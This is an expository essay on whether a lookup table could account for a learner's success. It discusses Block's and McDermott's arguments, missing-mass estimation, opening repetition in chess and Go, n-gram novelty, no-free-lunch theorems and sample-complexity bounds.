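The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) gives a similar example for conversation in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. The judge says "My name is Pradeep" and warns that a question about the name will come later. A complete table needs one branch for Pradeep, another for Fred, another for Michio and so on, all identical except for the name. A program that stores the name and repeats it when the judge asks needs only one branch for every name.

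Block thought that tricks might shrink his machine to a feasible size without making it any smarter. The judge could use only the 850 words of Basic English. The machine could also act bored or misread things, as people do, and give stock responses like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words.

McDermott responds by estimating how much the tricks would have to remove. He limits each message to 500 characters, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words, and still finds about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at a single turn, whereas the observable universe contains only about 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes. He puts the size of the tree for 50 exchanges at 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, although his own figures give 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. (Shieber's rate of 16.7 bits per second implies about 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ for an hour of conversation.) Tricks that shrank the tree enough to fit on a real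 computer would account for practically all of the program's ability to converse, so calling the result a lookup table would be misleading.

How much a table can be compressed depends on its contents. A table with 1,000 yes-or-no entries can be filled in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, but there are fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 900 bits. So whatever compression method is chosen in advance, fewer than one table in 10³⁰ has a description that saves more than a tenth of the space. Almost every table lacks a pattern that would allow a much shorter description. If a small machine, such as a neural network whose storage can be measured in bits, gives the right answers across a huge space, the answers must follow a pattern and the machine must in some way be using it.

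Some critics of Block would make compression part of the definition of intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested counting a system as intelligent only if it responds sensibly and avoids an exponential explosion of search. Shieber restates the condition in terms of storage, which must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replies that anyone who adds such a condition concedes his point, because the condition concerns the system's inner workings. He also asks whether the system has to avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it for long enough. People may only postpone it, in which case the stricter condition would rule them out too.

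### Tables made from programs

Block imagines programmers writing the table by hand. McDermott objects that the judge would then in effect be talking to the programmers with a delay, which would not be a fair test of the machine. He therefore proposes a different origin for the table.

Suppose there is an ordinary program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, which McDermott thinks we cannot rule out unless we give up on cognitive science. It reads a message, uses its stored beliefs to work out a reply, updates the beliefs and waits for the next message. Another program can now rewrite it mechanically without changing its behaviour:

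1. Create a separate branch for each of the 10³⁶⁷ messages that the judge might send.
2. In each branch the message is now fixed, so work out the reply in advance and put it in place of the reasoning.
3. Do the same for the next message in every branch, and continue until the hour runs out.

The result is Block's table, a list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, reply with that". The beliefs are no longer stored, but the replies still reflect them. For example, the name of Bertha's husband, Herb, now appears separately in every branch where the judge asks for it.

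Programmers use milder versions of these steps to make ordinary software run faster. McDermott asks at what point the program stops being intelligent, and finds no plausible point. He concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table.

That conclusion is premature. A series of small steps can add up to a large change even if no single step is decisive, as the four ways of adding ten-digit numbers show. The rewritten program has also lost the original's ability to continue into a second hour, because its table has no entries beyond the first. McDermott accepts that the table cannot run for as long but does not consider this a loss of intelligence.

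In his construction, the original program works out replies to conversations that nobody has ever had, and the table only records them. Similarly, a program calculates every entry in an endgame tablebase from the rules of chess. A learner that only stored its examples would have no program to work out the answers. Even with a memory five times the size of the Sun, it would need somebody to show it the right move in each of the 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ positions.

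The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objects to Block on other grounds in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005). He agrees that the machine is not intelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. If he is right, the example supports a form of behaviourism. Whether he is right depends largely on how much behaviour one counts. Block considers a judge who asks about the latest events in the Middle East, which a table written last year could not cover. He replies that an intelligent person may also be ignorant of the news, and that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for 25 years. That answers a single question, but a person can keep finding things out in ways that nobody has written down in advance. Block can match any stretch of that behaviour only by making the table bigger.

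*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, applies table substitution to language models. A model with fixed parameters has the same inputs and outputs as some lookup table. Hoel argues that no testable, non-trivial theory of consciousness could count such a table as conscious, and that language models are too close to these tables for such a theory to count them as conscious either. He makes an exception for systems that keep learning, as people do. McDermott's construction suggests a reply. His model of Aunt Bertha also learns, since it updates its beliefs after every message. It still has an equivalent table, because each entry depends on the whole conversation so far. Over any fixed period, a learner with a limited range of inputs has such a table too, so the existence of a table doesn't distinguish systems that learn from those that don't.

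## How much of the space a learner actually meets

The strongest objection to the argument from size is that most possible states never come up. A table of every legal chess position would take up five times the volume of the Sun, but a chess player does not need every position. If a few million states account for nearly everything a learner will face, it can do well by storing only those. Even the spam filter that only stores old e-mails works against a spammer who sends everyone the same message.

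Premise 2 compares the learner's coverage with all possible states. To find out whether a table could explain the learner's success, we have to compare that coverage with the states the learner is likely to meet.

### The chance of meeting a new state

The *missing mass* is the probability that the next state drawn never appeared in training. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it to the Bletchley Park codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Their solution, the *Good-Turing estimate*, is the number of states that appeared exactly once divided by the number of draws.

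This works because any draw in the sample could have come last. If it had, its state would have been new exactly when that state appears only once in the full sample. The share of draws that would have been new is therefore the number of states seen once divided by the number of draws. A state with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* draws with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* and summing *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ over all states gives the expected share, which equals the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 draws.

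Suppose a learner has trained on 1,000,000 random draws, and 600,000 states appeared exactly once. The chance that the next state is new is about 60 per cent. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts this estimate's worst-case average squared error at no more than 0.618/*n*, which here means a typical error of less than a tenth of a percentage point. As in Shieber's sampling argument, the number of possible states does not matter.

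The estimate assumes that the draws are independent and that the next one comes from the same source. Successive positions in a chess game are not independent, so a careful count takes one position from each game. The estimate is also less useful when the missing mass is tiny, because it is zero whenever no state appears exactly once, although a new state may still turn up once in ten million draws. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can estimate such small probabilities with small relative error for every possible source.

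### The best score a table can get

At best, a lookup table answers correctly whenever a state repeats and scores at chance when it does not. If *M* is the missing mass and *c* is the accuracy of the best fixed answer on new states, its expected score is at most

(1 − *M*) + *M* × *c*.

With a missing mass of 60 per cent and ten equally common answers, a lookup table that guesses on unseen states has an expected accuracy of at most 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 46 per cent. It reaches this ceiling only if it stored the right answer for every state it met.

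If a learner scores 70 per cent on the same task, repeated states can account for at most 40 points, so at least 30 must come from the 60 per cent of states that are new. The learner gets at least half of those right, where chance would give a tenth, so it generalises. A score of 45 per cent would not show whether the learner generalises, because both a lookup table and a mediocre generaliser could reach it. A test set containing only new states would show which it is, but building one requires access to the training data.

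### Where games stop repeating

In professional Go, the missing mass grows quickly with each move. *Moves to Unique Game* (Kierulf, 2017) searched almost 90,000 games for the move at which each one became unique. About 4 per cent of games were unique by move 5, and about 16 per cent by move 7. The median was between moves 11 and 12. The opening of a unique game appears exactly once in the collection, so these shares are Good-Turing estimates of the chance that the next professional game will be new by that move.

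In *Weiqi games as a tree*, Xu, Li and Zhou (2015) found that games in a smaller collection of 57,090 became unique after 12.4 moves on average, compared with about 13 in Kierulf's. Kierulf's collection had over 50% more games, which seems to have extended the table's coverage by roughly half a move, although the two collections may differ in other ways. Xu and colleagues also counted an opening and its rotations and mirror images as one. A table that did the same would already generalise a little, since each entry could cover up to eight different boards.

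Chess openings repeat even more. The rules allow 197,281 sequences for the first two moves by each player. *A study of memory effects in a chess database* (Schaigorodsky, Perotti and Billoni, 2015) found only 6,279 of them in 1.4 million games, and the most popular one began 7.8 per cent of the games. *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings* (Blasius and Tönjes, 2007) found that at half-move 12 (a half-move is one player's turn), the most popular 23 per cent of openings still accounted for 80 per cent of games. Beyond about half-move 15, rarely played lines made up the majority.

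This crossover point moves slowly as the database grows. In the simplest version of Blasius and Tönjes's model, it lies at half-move 1 + ln *N* for *N* games, so a thousand times as many games would move it from half-move 15 to half-move 22. The number of games a table needs would therefore grow exponentially with how far it follows play.

These counts of move sequences overstate how new the positions are, since different sequences often lead to the same position. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) checks positions instead. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker generated 50 games by having Stockfish choose among its three best moves, then searched for each position in a database of 2.7 million games between strong players. New positions became common after about move nine. Coverage was lowest around move 30, with about 20 pieces on the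 board, and rose again from about move 49, as some games reached the seven pieces that endgame tablebases can handle. Fifty games is a small sample, and engines may leave familiar lines sooner than people do.

Human experts also rely on memory at the start of a game. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. But a table that covers the first 16 half-moves of an 80-half-move game gives a move for only a fifth of the positions. A player who relied on the table and moved at random everywhere else would lose to any competent opponent.

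Even among good moves, chess has too many lines of play for a table to cover. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) supports an earlier estimate that the number of playable opening lines is roughly the square root of the number of legal ones. With about 30 legal moves per turn, that leaves hundreds of trillions of playable lines for the first ten moves by each side.

### Common states and rare ones

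The same imbalance appears when no human is playing. DeepMind's AlphaZero method trains a neural network by having it play against itself. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) ranked the board positions in such games from most to least frequent. The positions roughly followed *Zipf's law*, in which an item's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α. When α is 1, the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Neumann and Gros found values of α between about 0.8 and 1.0.

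Most of this pattern comes from the way games branch. If every position leads to *b* others and the players choose at random, there are *b*ᵈ positions after *d* moves, and each occurs in one game out of *b*ᵈ. A position's frequency is therefore roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Neumann and Gros got a similar curve from random play under the real rules of Connect Four and Pentago, another board game.

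The share of visits that a table can cover depends heavily on the exact exponent. If Zipf's law held for all 4.5 trillion Connect Four positions, the million most common positions would make up 48 per cent of all visits with α = 1, but only 4 per cent with α = 0.8. Knowing that a few states are very common is therefore not enough to estimate the missing mass, so we need to measure it directly.

AlphaZero's networks also predict who will win from each position. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros compared these predictions with the true results and found the smallest errors on the most frequent positions. These are mostly early positions, which take a conventional search program the longest to solve, so practice evidently mattered more than difficulty. The error rose smoothly as positions became rarer, whereas a theory that treats each position as a separate task predicts a sudden jump. Neumann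 and Gros suggest that the error rose smoothly because positions are not independent tasks, which would mean that learning about one helps with others.

Training on common states can also direct learning to the wrong ones. In checkers and the African board game Oware, many games converge on a small set of endings, so some late positions are among the most frequent even though they matter little. Beyond a certain size, larger networks predicted these late positions better but important early ones worse, and they played worse overall.

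### Repeated words and new texts

For a language model, the state is the whole text so far. Researchers measure how much of a new text is already in a *corpus*, a large collection of writing, by counting the *n-grams* (sequences of *n* words or tokens) that appear in both. *How much do language models copy from their training data* (2021) did this for Wikitext-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles containing about 100 million words. In articles kept out of training, 6 per cent of word pairs and 31 per cent of three-word sequences were new. Most sequences of five or more words were new.

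These figures limit how often a table can predict the next word correctly. A program that looks up the previous two words and picks one of the words that followed them in training can be right at most 69 per cent of the time, because in the other 31 per cent of cases the correct word never followed that pair. Looking up only one previous word raises the maximum to 94 per cent, but makes it much harder to choose among the stored continuations. With four previous words the choice is easier, but the maximum falls below 50 per cent.

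*Infini-gram* (2024) removes the fixed length. Its program finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in a corpus of a trillion tokens, and predicts the next token from what followed there. A long new text is extremely unlikely to occur in the corpus in full, but its last few words often do. The program only stores text, yet it generalises, because it ignores the earlier part of the current text and so uses the same stored passage for many different states. Combining it with neural language models can improve their predictions.

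How much language models repeat their training text depends on the length of the sequence. The Wikitext-103 study found that models produced fewer new pairs and triples than human writers, but more new sequences of over six words. By contrast, Merrill and Elazar (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found that beyond four words, text from Pythia, a family of openly available models, was less novel than human text, and that larger models repeated more. The two findings may not conflict, because the studies used different models and corpora. Merrill and Elazar also found that models predict the end of a sequence better if that sequence was frequent in training, much as AlphaZero's networks do with common positions.

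### Images and the convex hull

Even two shots of the same scene differ in some pixels, so two photographs are almost never identical unless one is a copy of the other. A lookup table of whole images would therefore score at chance on new ones. But if images vary in only a few respects, a training set might contain an image close to each one that matters.

The *intrinsic dimension* of a set of data is the number of variables needed to describe its variation. Photographs from a camera circling a statue may have millions of pixels, but a single angle distinguishes them, so their intrinsic dimension is one. In 2021, Phillip Pope and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 150,528 numbers per image. Even 26 dimensions is a lot for a learner that relies on similar examples, because halving the typical distance to the nearest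 stored example takes about 2²⁶, or 67 million, times as many examples. With 43 dimensions, it takes nearly nine trillion times as many.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new images do not lie between the training images. They treat each image as a point, with one coordinate for each number that encodes the image. The *convex hull* of the training set is the set of all weighted averages of its points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. On the usual definition, a learner *interpolates* when a new point falls inside the hull and *extrapolates* when it falls outside.

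For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training points only if there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* of them. That threshold is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions and 10¹¹⁵ for the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image. Balestriero and colleagues found the same trend in real data. They ran ImageNet pictures through a trained network that turns each one into 512 numbers, then kept a random few. With ten numbers, 90 per cent of test images fell inside the hull of a million training images, but with 30, only 1 per cent did.

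New points can fall outside the region enclosed by the training data even when the data has a low intrinsic dimension. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, but a new point on it always lies outside the polygon formed by the points already marked. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, which is two for a circle.

The circle also shows why extrapolation in this sense need not be hard. With a million evenly spaced points, a new point on the circle lies outside the polygon by at most five trillionths of the radius. Black-and-white images are an even clearer case. Each is a corner of a cube with one dimension per pixel, and no corner of a cube is an average of the others. A handwritten 7 with one flipped pixel would lie outside the hull even if the training set contained every other possible image.

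Conversely, a point inside the hull can be hard to classify. Suppose a learner has seen every number up to a million labelled as prime or not prime, except one in the middle. That number lies between its neighbours, but the learner can't tell whether it is prime by averaging their labels.

Balestriero and colleagues also argue that the convex hull of the training data is a poor guide to how well a learner generalises, since networks do well on images outside it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that test images fall outside the hull but describes the extent of extrapolation as "significant yet limited". *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) likewise considers the hull too strict a boundary for where a fitted model can be trusted. A point's distance from the training data, measured in a way that suits the task, is more informative than whether the point lies inside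 the hull.

### When an exact match explains success

Exact matches can explain success when the score is no higher than the table's ceiling. They could account for good moves in a popular chess opening or correct answers to test questions that were in the training data, but not for good play in the middle of a chess game or high accuracy on new photographs, where nearly every state is new. Premise 2 needs to refer to the missing mass of the test, because a learner that has covered a minute fraction of the possible states may still have met most of those on which it is tested.

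The missing mass also depends on who chooses the states. A program that has stored the masters' openings will recognise most of the first few moves against a master, but an opponent can deliberately avoid those openings. Pleiss and colleagues produced unfamiliar positions by making ten random legal moves for each side and discarding any position already in the database.

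## Why generalising requires assumptions

In the middle of a chess game nearly every position is new, so a player who has learned to do well there must be generalising. A large state space makes generalising necessary for success, but doesn't make it possible. Examples give answers only for the states they contain, so to answer for any other state, a learner needs an assumption about how the answers to different states relate.

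In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. Logic alone cannot justify the expectation, because a world where familiar patterns stop involves no contradiction. Experience cannot justify it either, because relying on past success already assumes that the future will resemble the past. In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman added that even someone who trusts the past has to decide which pattern to continue. Call a thing *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the same evidence supports two conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date, that they will be green and that they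 will be blue.

### Mitchell's argument

In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner with no preference among rules cannot generalise at all. A small task, adapted from Sterkenburg and Grünwald, shows why. The learner must predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no inputs: whether it is hot, whether it is brightly coloured and whether it smells bad. These inputs have 2³ = 8 possible combinations. A rule labels each combination tasty or not tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

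Each bowl the learner tastes eliminates half of the remaining rules. After five bowls, eight rules remain, one for each way of labelling the three bowls it has not tried. For each of those three bowls, four of the remaining rules give "tasty" and four give "not tasty", so the learner cannot choose a label by majority.

Now suppose the learner considers only *conjunctions*, which are rules that require every condition in a list, such as "hot and not smelly". There are 3³ = 27 of these, because for each of the three inputs, a rule can require a yes, require a no or ignore it.

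| Bowl | Label in training | Vote of all remaining rules | Remaining conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, bright, not smelly | Tasty | – | Tasty |
| Hot, dull, not smelly | Tasty | – | Tasty |
| Hot, bright, smelly | Not tasty | – | Not tasty |
| Cold, bright, not smelly | Not tasty | – | Not tasty |
| Cold, dull, smelly | Not tasty | – | Not tasty |
| Hot, dull, smelly | None | 4 to 4 | Not tasty |
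| Cold, bright, smelly | None | 4 to 4 | Not tasty |
| Cold, dull, not smelly | None | 4 to 4 | Not tasty |

"Hot and not smelly" is the only allowed rule that fits all five labels, so the learner now has a definite answer for every new bowl. Those answers depend on the five examples and on the restriction, which is a form of inductive bias. They may still be wrong, because the seven other rules that fit the examples each disagree with this one about at least one new bowl.

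The tie remains in a larger space. With 100 yes/no inputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. After a million labelled examples, the rules that fit them are still evenly divided on every unlabelled state, and there are far more unlabelled states than in the oatmeal task.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert turned this tie into a theorem about every possible learner in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). For tasks with yes/no answers, it runs as follows. Take any learning algorithm, any finite set of inputs, any probabilities with which those inputs turn up, and any number of examples too small to cover them all. Measure the learner's error only on inputs outside the training set, counting each wrong answer as one mistake. Then average over every possible target function, meaning every rule that could be the true one, with equal weight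 on each. The result is always

average error outside the training set = 1/2.

The proof starts with a fixed set of training examples and one unseen input. Exactly half of the target functions that agree with the examples give "yes" on that input, so whatever the learner answers, it is wrong for half of them. This holds for every unseen input and every training set, so the learner's average error rate over all of them is also a half.

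In the oatmeal task, the conjunction learner gets all three new bowls right under one of the eight remaining rules, two right under three of them, one right under another three, and none right under the last. It averages one and a half right, as would a learner that gave the opposite answers. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey, explains the theorem by noting that for every task on which a learner does well, there is an inverse task, with the labels of all unseen inputs flipped, on which it does equally badly.

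The theorem applies even to methods that seem unreasonable. Practitioners often choose between learning methods by *cross-validation*, which means training each method on part of the data, scoring it on the rest and keeping the one with the best score. Wolpert compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one with the worst score. On the average Wolpert uses, the two do equally well.

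Testing only on unseen inputs matters in a small space, because memorised inputs would otherwise raise the score. A lookup table that stores five of the eight bowls and guesses on the other three is right 81 per cent of the time, on average, across all eight. In a large space, excluding the memorised inputs can make almost no difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the case of 40 yes/no inputs, with all combinations equally likely and fewer than a million training examples. The expected error outside the training set then differs from the expected overall error by less than about one in a million.

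The equal weighting of target functions is a more serious restriction, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version of the result without it. For every learner that sees at most half of the inputs, there is some task on which its expected error over all inputs is at least a quarter, although another learner gets that task completely right. The bound is a quarter because at least half of the inputs are unseen, and the learner is wrong on average on at least half of those. The second learner can simply ignore its data and always output the rule that is correct for that task. It would do badly on other tasks, but the result still shows that no learner does well on every task that some learner can solve.

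### Whether real tasks are random

The most common reply to Wolpert is that real tasks do not come from a uniform draw over all target functions. Under such a draw, the label of each unseen input is in effect a separate coin toss, so all learners do equally badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote Rao and colleagues, who in 1995 called this the definition of a random universe "in which learning is impossible".

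Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that he never claimed real tasks were uniformly distributed. He uses the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms. He adds that showing real tasks to be non-uniform does not show which learner to use, since a non-uniform world could just as well favour anti-cross-validation. The choice depends on whether the learner's bias suits the tasks it gets, and its defenders have to argue for that separately. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert puts the burden of proof on one side only, because he gives no good reason to assume a uniform distribution over tasks, or any distribution at all.

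*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence about what real tasks are like. It uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. Random bits almost never have a much shorter description, for the same reason that almost no lookup table does. The chance that any description saves at least *k* bits is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ.

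Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real labels look random by using trained networks to compress them. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have 50,000 photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of object, and the sender wants to transmit the labels. Listing them takes about 166,000 bits. The sender can instead transmit a compressed network that predicts the labels, along with enough information to correct its mistakes. If that takes fewer bits in total, the labels contain a pattern. If the labels were random, the chance of saving even 100 bits would be less than one in 10²⁹. Goldblum and colleagues report large savings on two standard image collections and on most of the tables of data they tried, even after counting the code needed to unpack the network.

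They also prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that the further a rule beats chance on random labels, the longer its description must be, because the description has to hold information about those labels. For example, no rule with a million-bit description is likely to get more than about 52 per cent of a billion random yes/no labels right. Much shorter rules can do far better on real labels.

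The measurements by Goldblum and colleagues are good evidence against a uniform draw, although people tend to collect data where they already expect to find a pattern. They do not escape Hume's dilemma, because moving from past datasets to the next one is itself an induction. Wolpert had complained that earlier arguments from complexity assumed that simple targets were more likely. The measurements support that assumption, but nobody can derive it from logic alone.

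Simplicity also depends on the language the programs are written in. In a language that has a basic word for "grue" but none for "green", the grue rule for emeralds would be shorter. Translating between two programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, so the choice of language hardly matters for long descriptions but can change which of two short descriptions is shorter.

A short description also doesn't make a task learnable for every learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. A simple version starts with any program that predicts the next item in a series of zeros and ones. Running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction produces a series that the program gets wrong every time. Yet this series has a description only slightly longer than the program, and another program could predict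 it perfectly.

### Guarantees relative to a model

Learning theorists routinely prove that sensible methods work, which seems hard to square with Wolpert's theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the conflict by separating a method from the assumptions it works with. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a *hypothesis class*, which is the set of rules the learner is able to end up with. *Empirical risk minimisation*, for example, picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. For a class *H* with |*H*| rules and *n* random examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

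√(ln|*H*| / 2*n*).

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.9 percentage points, whatever the true target. A method that instead picks the rule with the *most* mistakes ends up within 1.9 points of the worst rule in the class. If the best rule is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the worst 90 per cent, the two methods are clearly not equally justified.

Wolpert argues that the guarantee does not refute him, however large the space is, unless one assumes something about the targets. He maintains this even though, in a large space, the error on all inputs is practically the same as the error on unseen ones. The calculation by Sterkenburg and Grünwald shows why. If the target is drawn uniformly over a huge space, each of the 1,000 rules will almost certainly agree with it on about half of the inputs, so the best and the worst rule are both wrong about 50 per cent of the time. The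 guarantee of finishing close to the best rule still holds, but it is useless here because that rule does no better than chance.

A guarantee of this kind is therefore useful only if the hypothesis class contains a good rule. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes the resulting justification as relative to the model: the method does well by the standard of the class, but no class is good for every task. The choice of class needs other grounds, such as knowledge of the subject, and those grounds will rest on earlier inductions.

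Those grounds can differ from one task to the next. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of confusing the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. The second claim does not follow from the first. A chess program and a spam filter, for example, can rely on different regularities. Each local assumption still needs support, so the sceptic can keep asking for justification. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the problem less troubling in this form, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think that settles it. They think the local view is closer to how people justify conclusions in practice, but accept that fully justifying a learner's conclusions leads back to Hume's original problem.

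### What a restriction buys

How much a good restriction helps depends on how many rules it leaves. Suppose a spam filter records whether each of 100 words appears in an e-mail, so its input is one of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of yes and no. Suppose also the true rule is a conjunction, such as "contains *prize* and *claim* but not *meeting*". There are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, conjunctions on 100 inputs.

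The learner can avoid checking them one by one by writing down all 100 of the first spam message's answers as conditions. It then strikes out every condition that a later spam message breaks. The conditions of the true rule always stay on the list, so the list never flags a legitimate message.

A short calculation gives the number of examples the learner needs. A rule counts as bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new inputs.

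1. A bad rule gets a random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it gets *m* independent examples right with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*).
2. The class contains at most |*H*| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all *m* examples is below |*H*| × e^(−ε*m*).
3. To keep this probability at or below δ, it is enough to have

*m* = (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

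With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule in the class that fits them all has an error of at most ε. The calculation assumes that the true rule is in the class and that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples. The table shows the number of examples sufficient for an error of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence (ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05).

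| Yes/no inputs | States | Examples if the rule is a conjunction | Examples if any rule is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10⁶ | 2,500 | 7 × 10⁷ |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 11,300 | 9 × 10³¹ |
| 200 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 22,300 | 1.1 × 10⁶² |

Going from 100 inputs to 200 squares the number of states but only about doubles the number of examples needed to learn conjunctions. This is because the formula contains the logarithm of the size of the class, not the size of the input space. When every rule is possible, ln|*H*| is 2¹⁰⁰ × ln 2 for 100 inputs, and the formula gives about 69 times as many examples as there are states, enough for a learner to fill in a table instead.

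The formula also doesn't depend on which rules are in the class, only on how many there are. A class of 3¹⁰⁰ rules picked at random would need the same 11,300 examples if it included the true rule. Conjunctions are useful only where the true rule is a conjunction or close to one, and they make up a tiny share of all possible rules. If the true rule is "contains *prize* or *lottery*", no conjunction matches it. The weaker guarantee for empirical risk minimisation still applies, but it takes about 550,000 examples to get within one percentage point of the best conjunction, which may be a poor filter.

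The calculation also applies to small neural networks. The 62-parameter adder from the AdderBoard contest holds at most 3,968 bits, so its design allows at most 2³⁹⁶⁸ rules. If a network of this design fits about 275,000 random sums perfectly, then with 95 per cent confidence it gets at least 99 per cent of all 10²⁰ sums right. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each would need about a trillion examples for the same guarantee.

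A learner can also rank the rules instead of excluding any. Goldblum and colleagues give a bound that favours rules with short descriptions. If the shortest program for a rule has *K* bits, then with probability 1 − δ its error on new inputs exceeds its error on *n* training examples by at most

√((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

With 100,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 6 percentage points for a rule of 1,000 bits. For a rule of a million bits, the margin is over 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but the length of any compressed version of the rule is an upper limit on it, which is enough for the bound.

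### VC dimension

Many hypothesis classes contain infinitely many rules, so counting them does not help. For example, there are infinitely many rules that split a flat surface with a straight line, because the line can lie at any angle and in any position. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the count with the *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible labelling is matched by some rule in the class.

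The VC dimension of straight lines is three. If three points form a triangle, a line can produce any of the 2³ = 8 "yes" or "no" labellings, counting those where all three points are on the same side. No four points allow all 16 labellings. For instance, if two opposite corners of a square are labelled "yes" and the other two "no", no straight line separates the two pairs.

The VC dimension measures how many examples a class of rules can memorise. If a class can match any labelling of 1,000 particular inputs, then a perfect fit to those inputs is no evidence of a pattern, because the class could have fit random labels too. Over 100 binary variables, the class of conjunctions has a VC dimension of 100, and the class of all rules has a VC dimension of 2¹⁰⁰. In guarantees for infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces ln|*H*|, apart from constants and a slowly growing factor. If the VC dimension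 is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every task, as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* notes.

The VC dimension of a set of rules need not match its number of parameters. For example, a set of rules might answer "yes" wherever a wave is above zero, with the wave's frequency as the only parameter. Its VC dimension is infinite because any number of points can be placed so that, for every possible labelling, some high enough frequency matches it.

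Large neural networks can fit even random labels. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains that this leaves these guarantees valid but too loose to account for how well such networks do on new photographs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that for networks the class is far too broad to represent the learner's bias, which must come partly from the training method.

### Why smoothness is too weak

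When inputs are measurements, such as pixel brightness or a robot's joint angles, it is natural to assume *smoothness*, meaning that similar inputs have similar answers. Nearest-neighbour prediction relies on this assumption. It works well with one or two measurements, but the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of measurements. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

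Suppose each measurement runs from 0 to 1 and a learner needs a stored example near every possible input. If we divide each range into ten equal parts, putting one example in every cell takes ten examples for one measurement, 100 for two and 10²⁰ for 20.

The number of examples needed depends on what counts as near. If each of the 20 measurements may differ by up to 0.1, about 10¹⁴ evenly spaced examples are enough. If the straight-line distance must be at most 0.1, the learner needs at least 4 × 10²¹. With a million random examples, the nearest one typically differs from a new input by more than a quarter of the full range on at least one measurement.

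Smoothness helps little here because it leaves distant regions independent of each other. A smooth function can have a gentle bump or a gentle dip in each of the 10²⁰ cells, in any combination. Examples from a million cells give no information about the others, because in each remaining cell, half of the functions that fit the examples have a bump and half have a dip. This is the same tie as in Mitchell's argument, with cells in place of states.

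Pope and colleagues estimate that photographs vary in at least 26 independent ways. Networks that recognise new photographs after training on about a million must therefore rely on some regularity stronger than smoothness.

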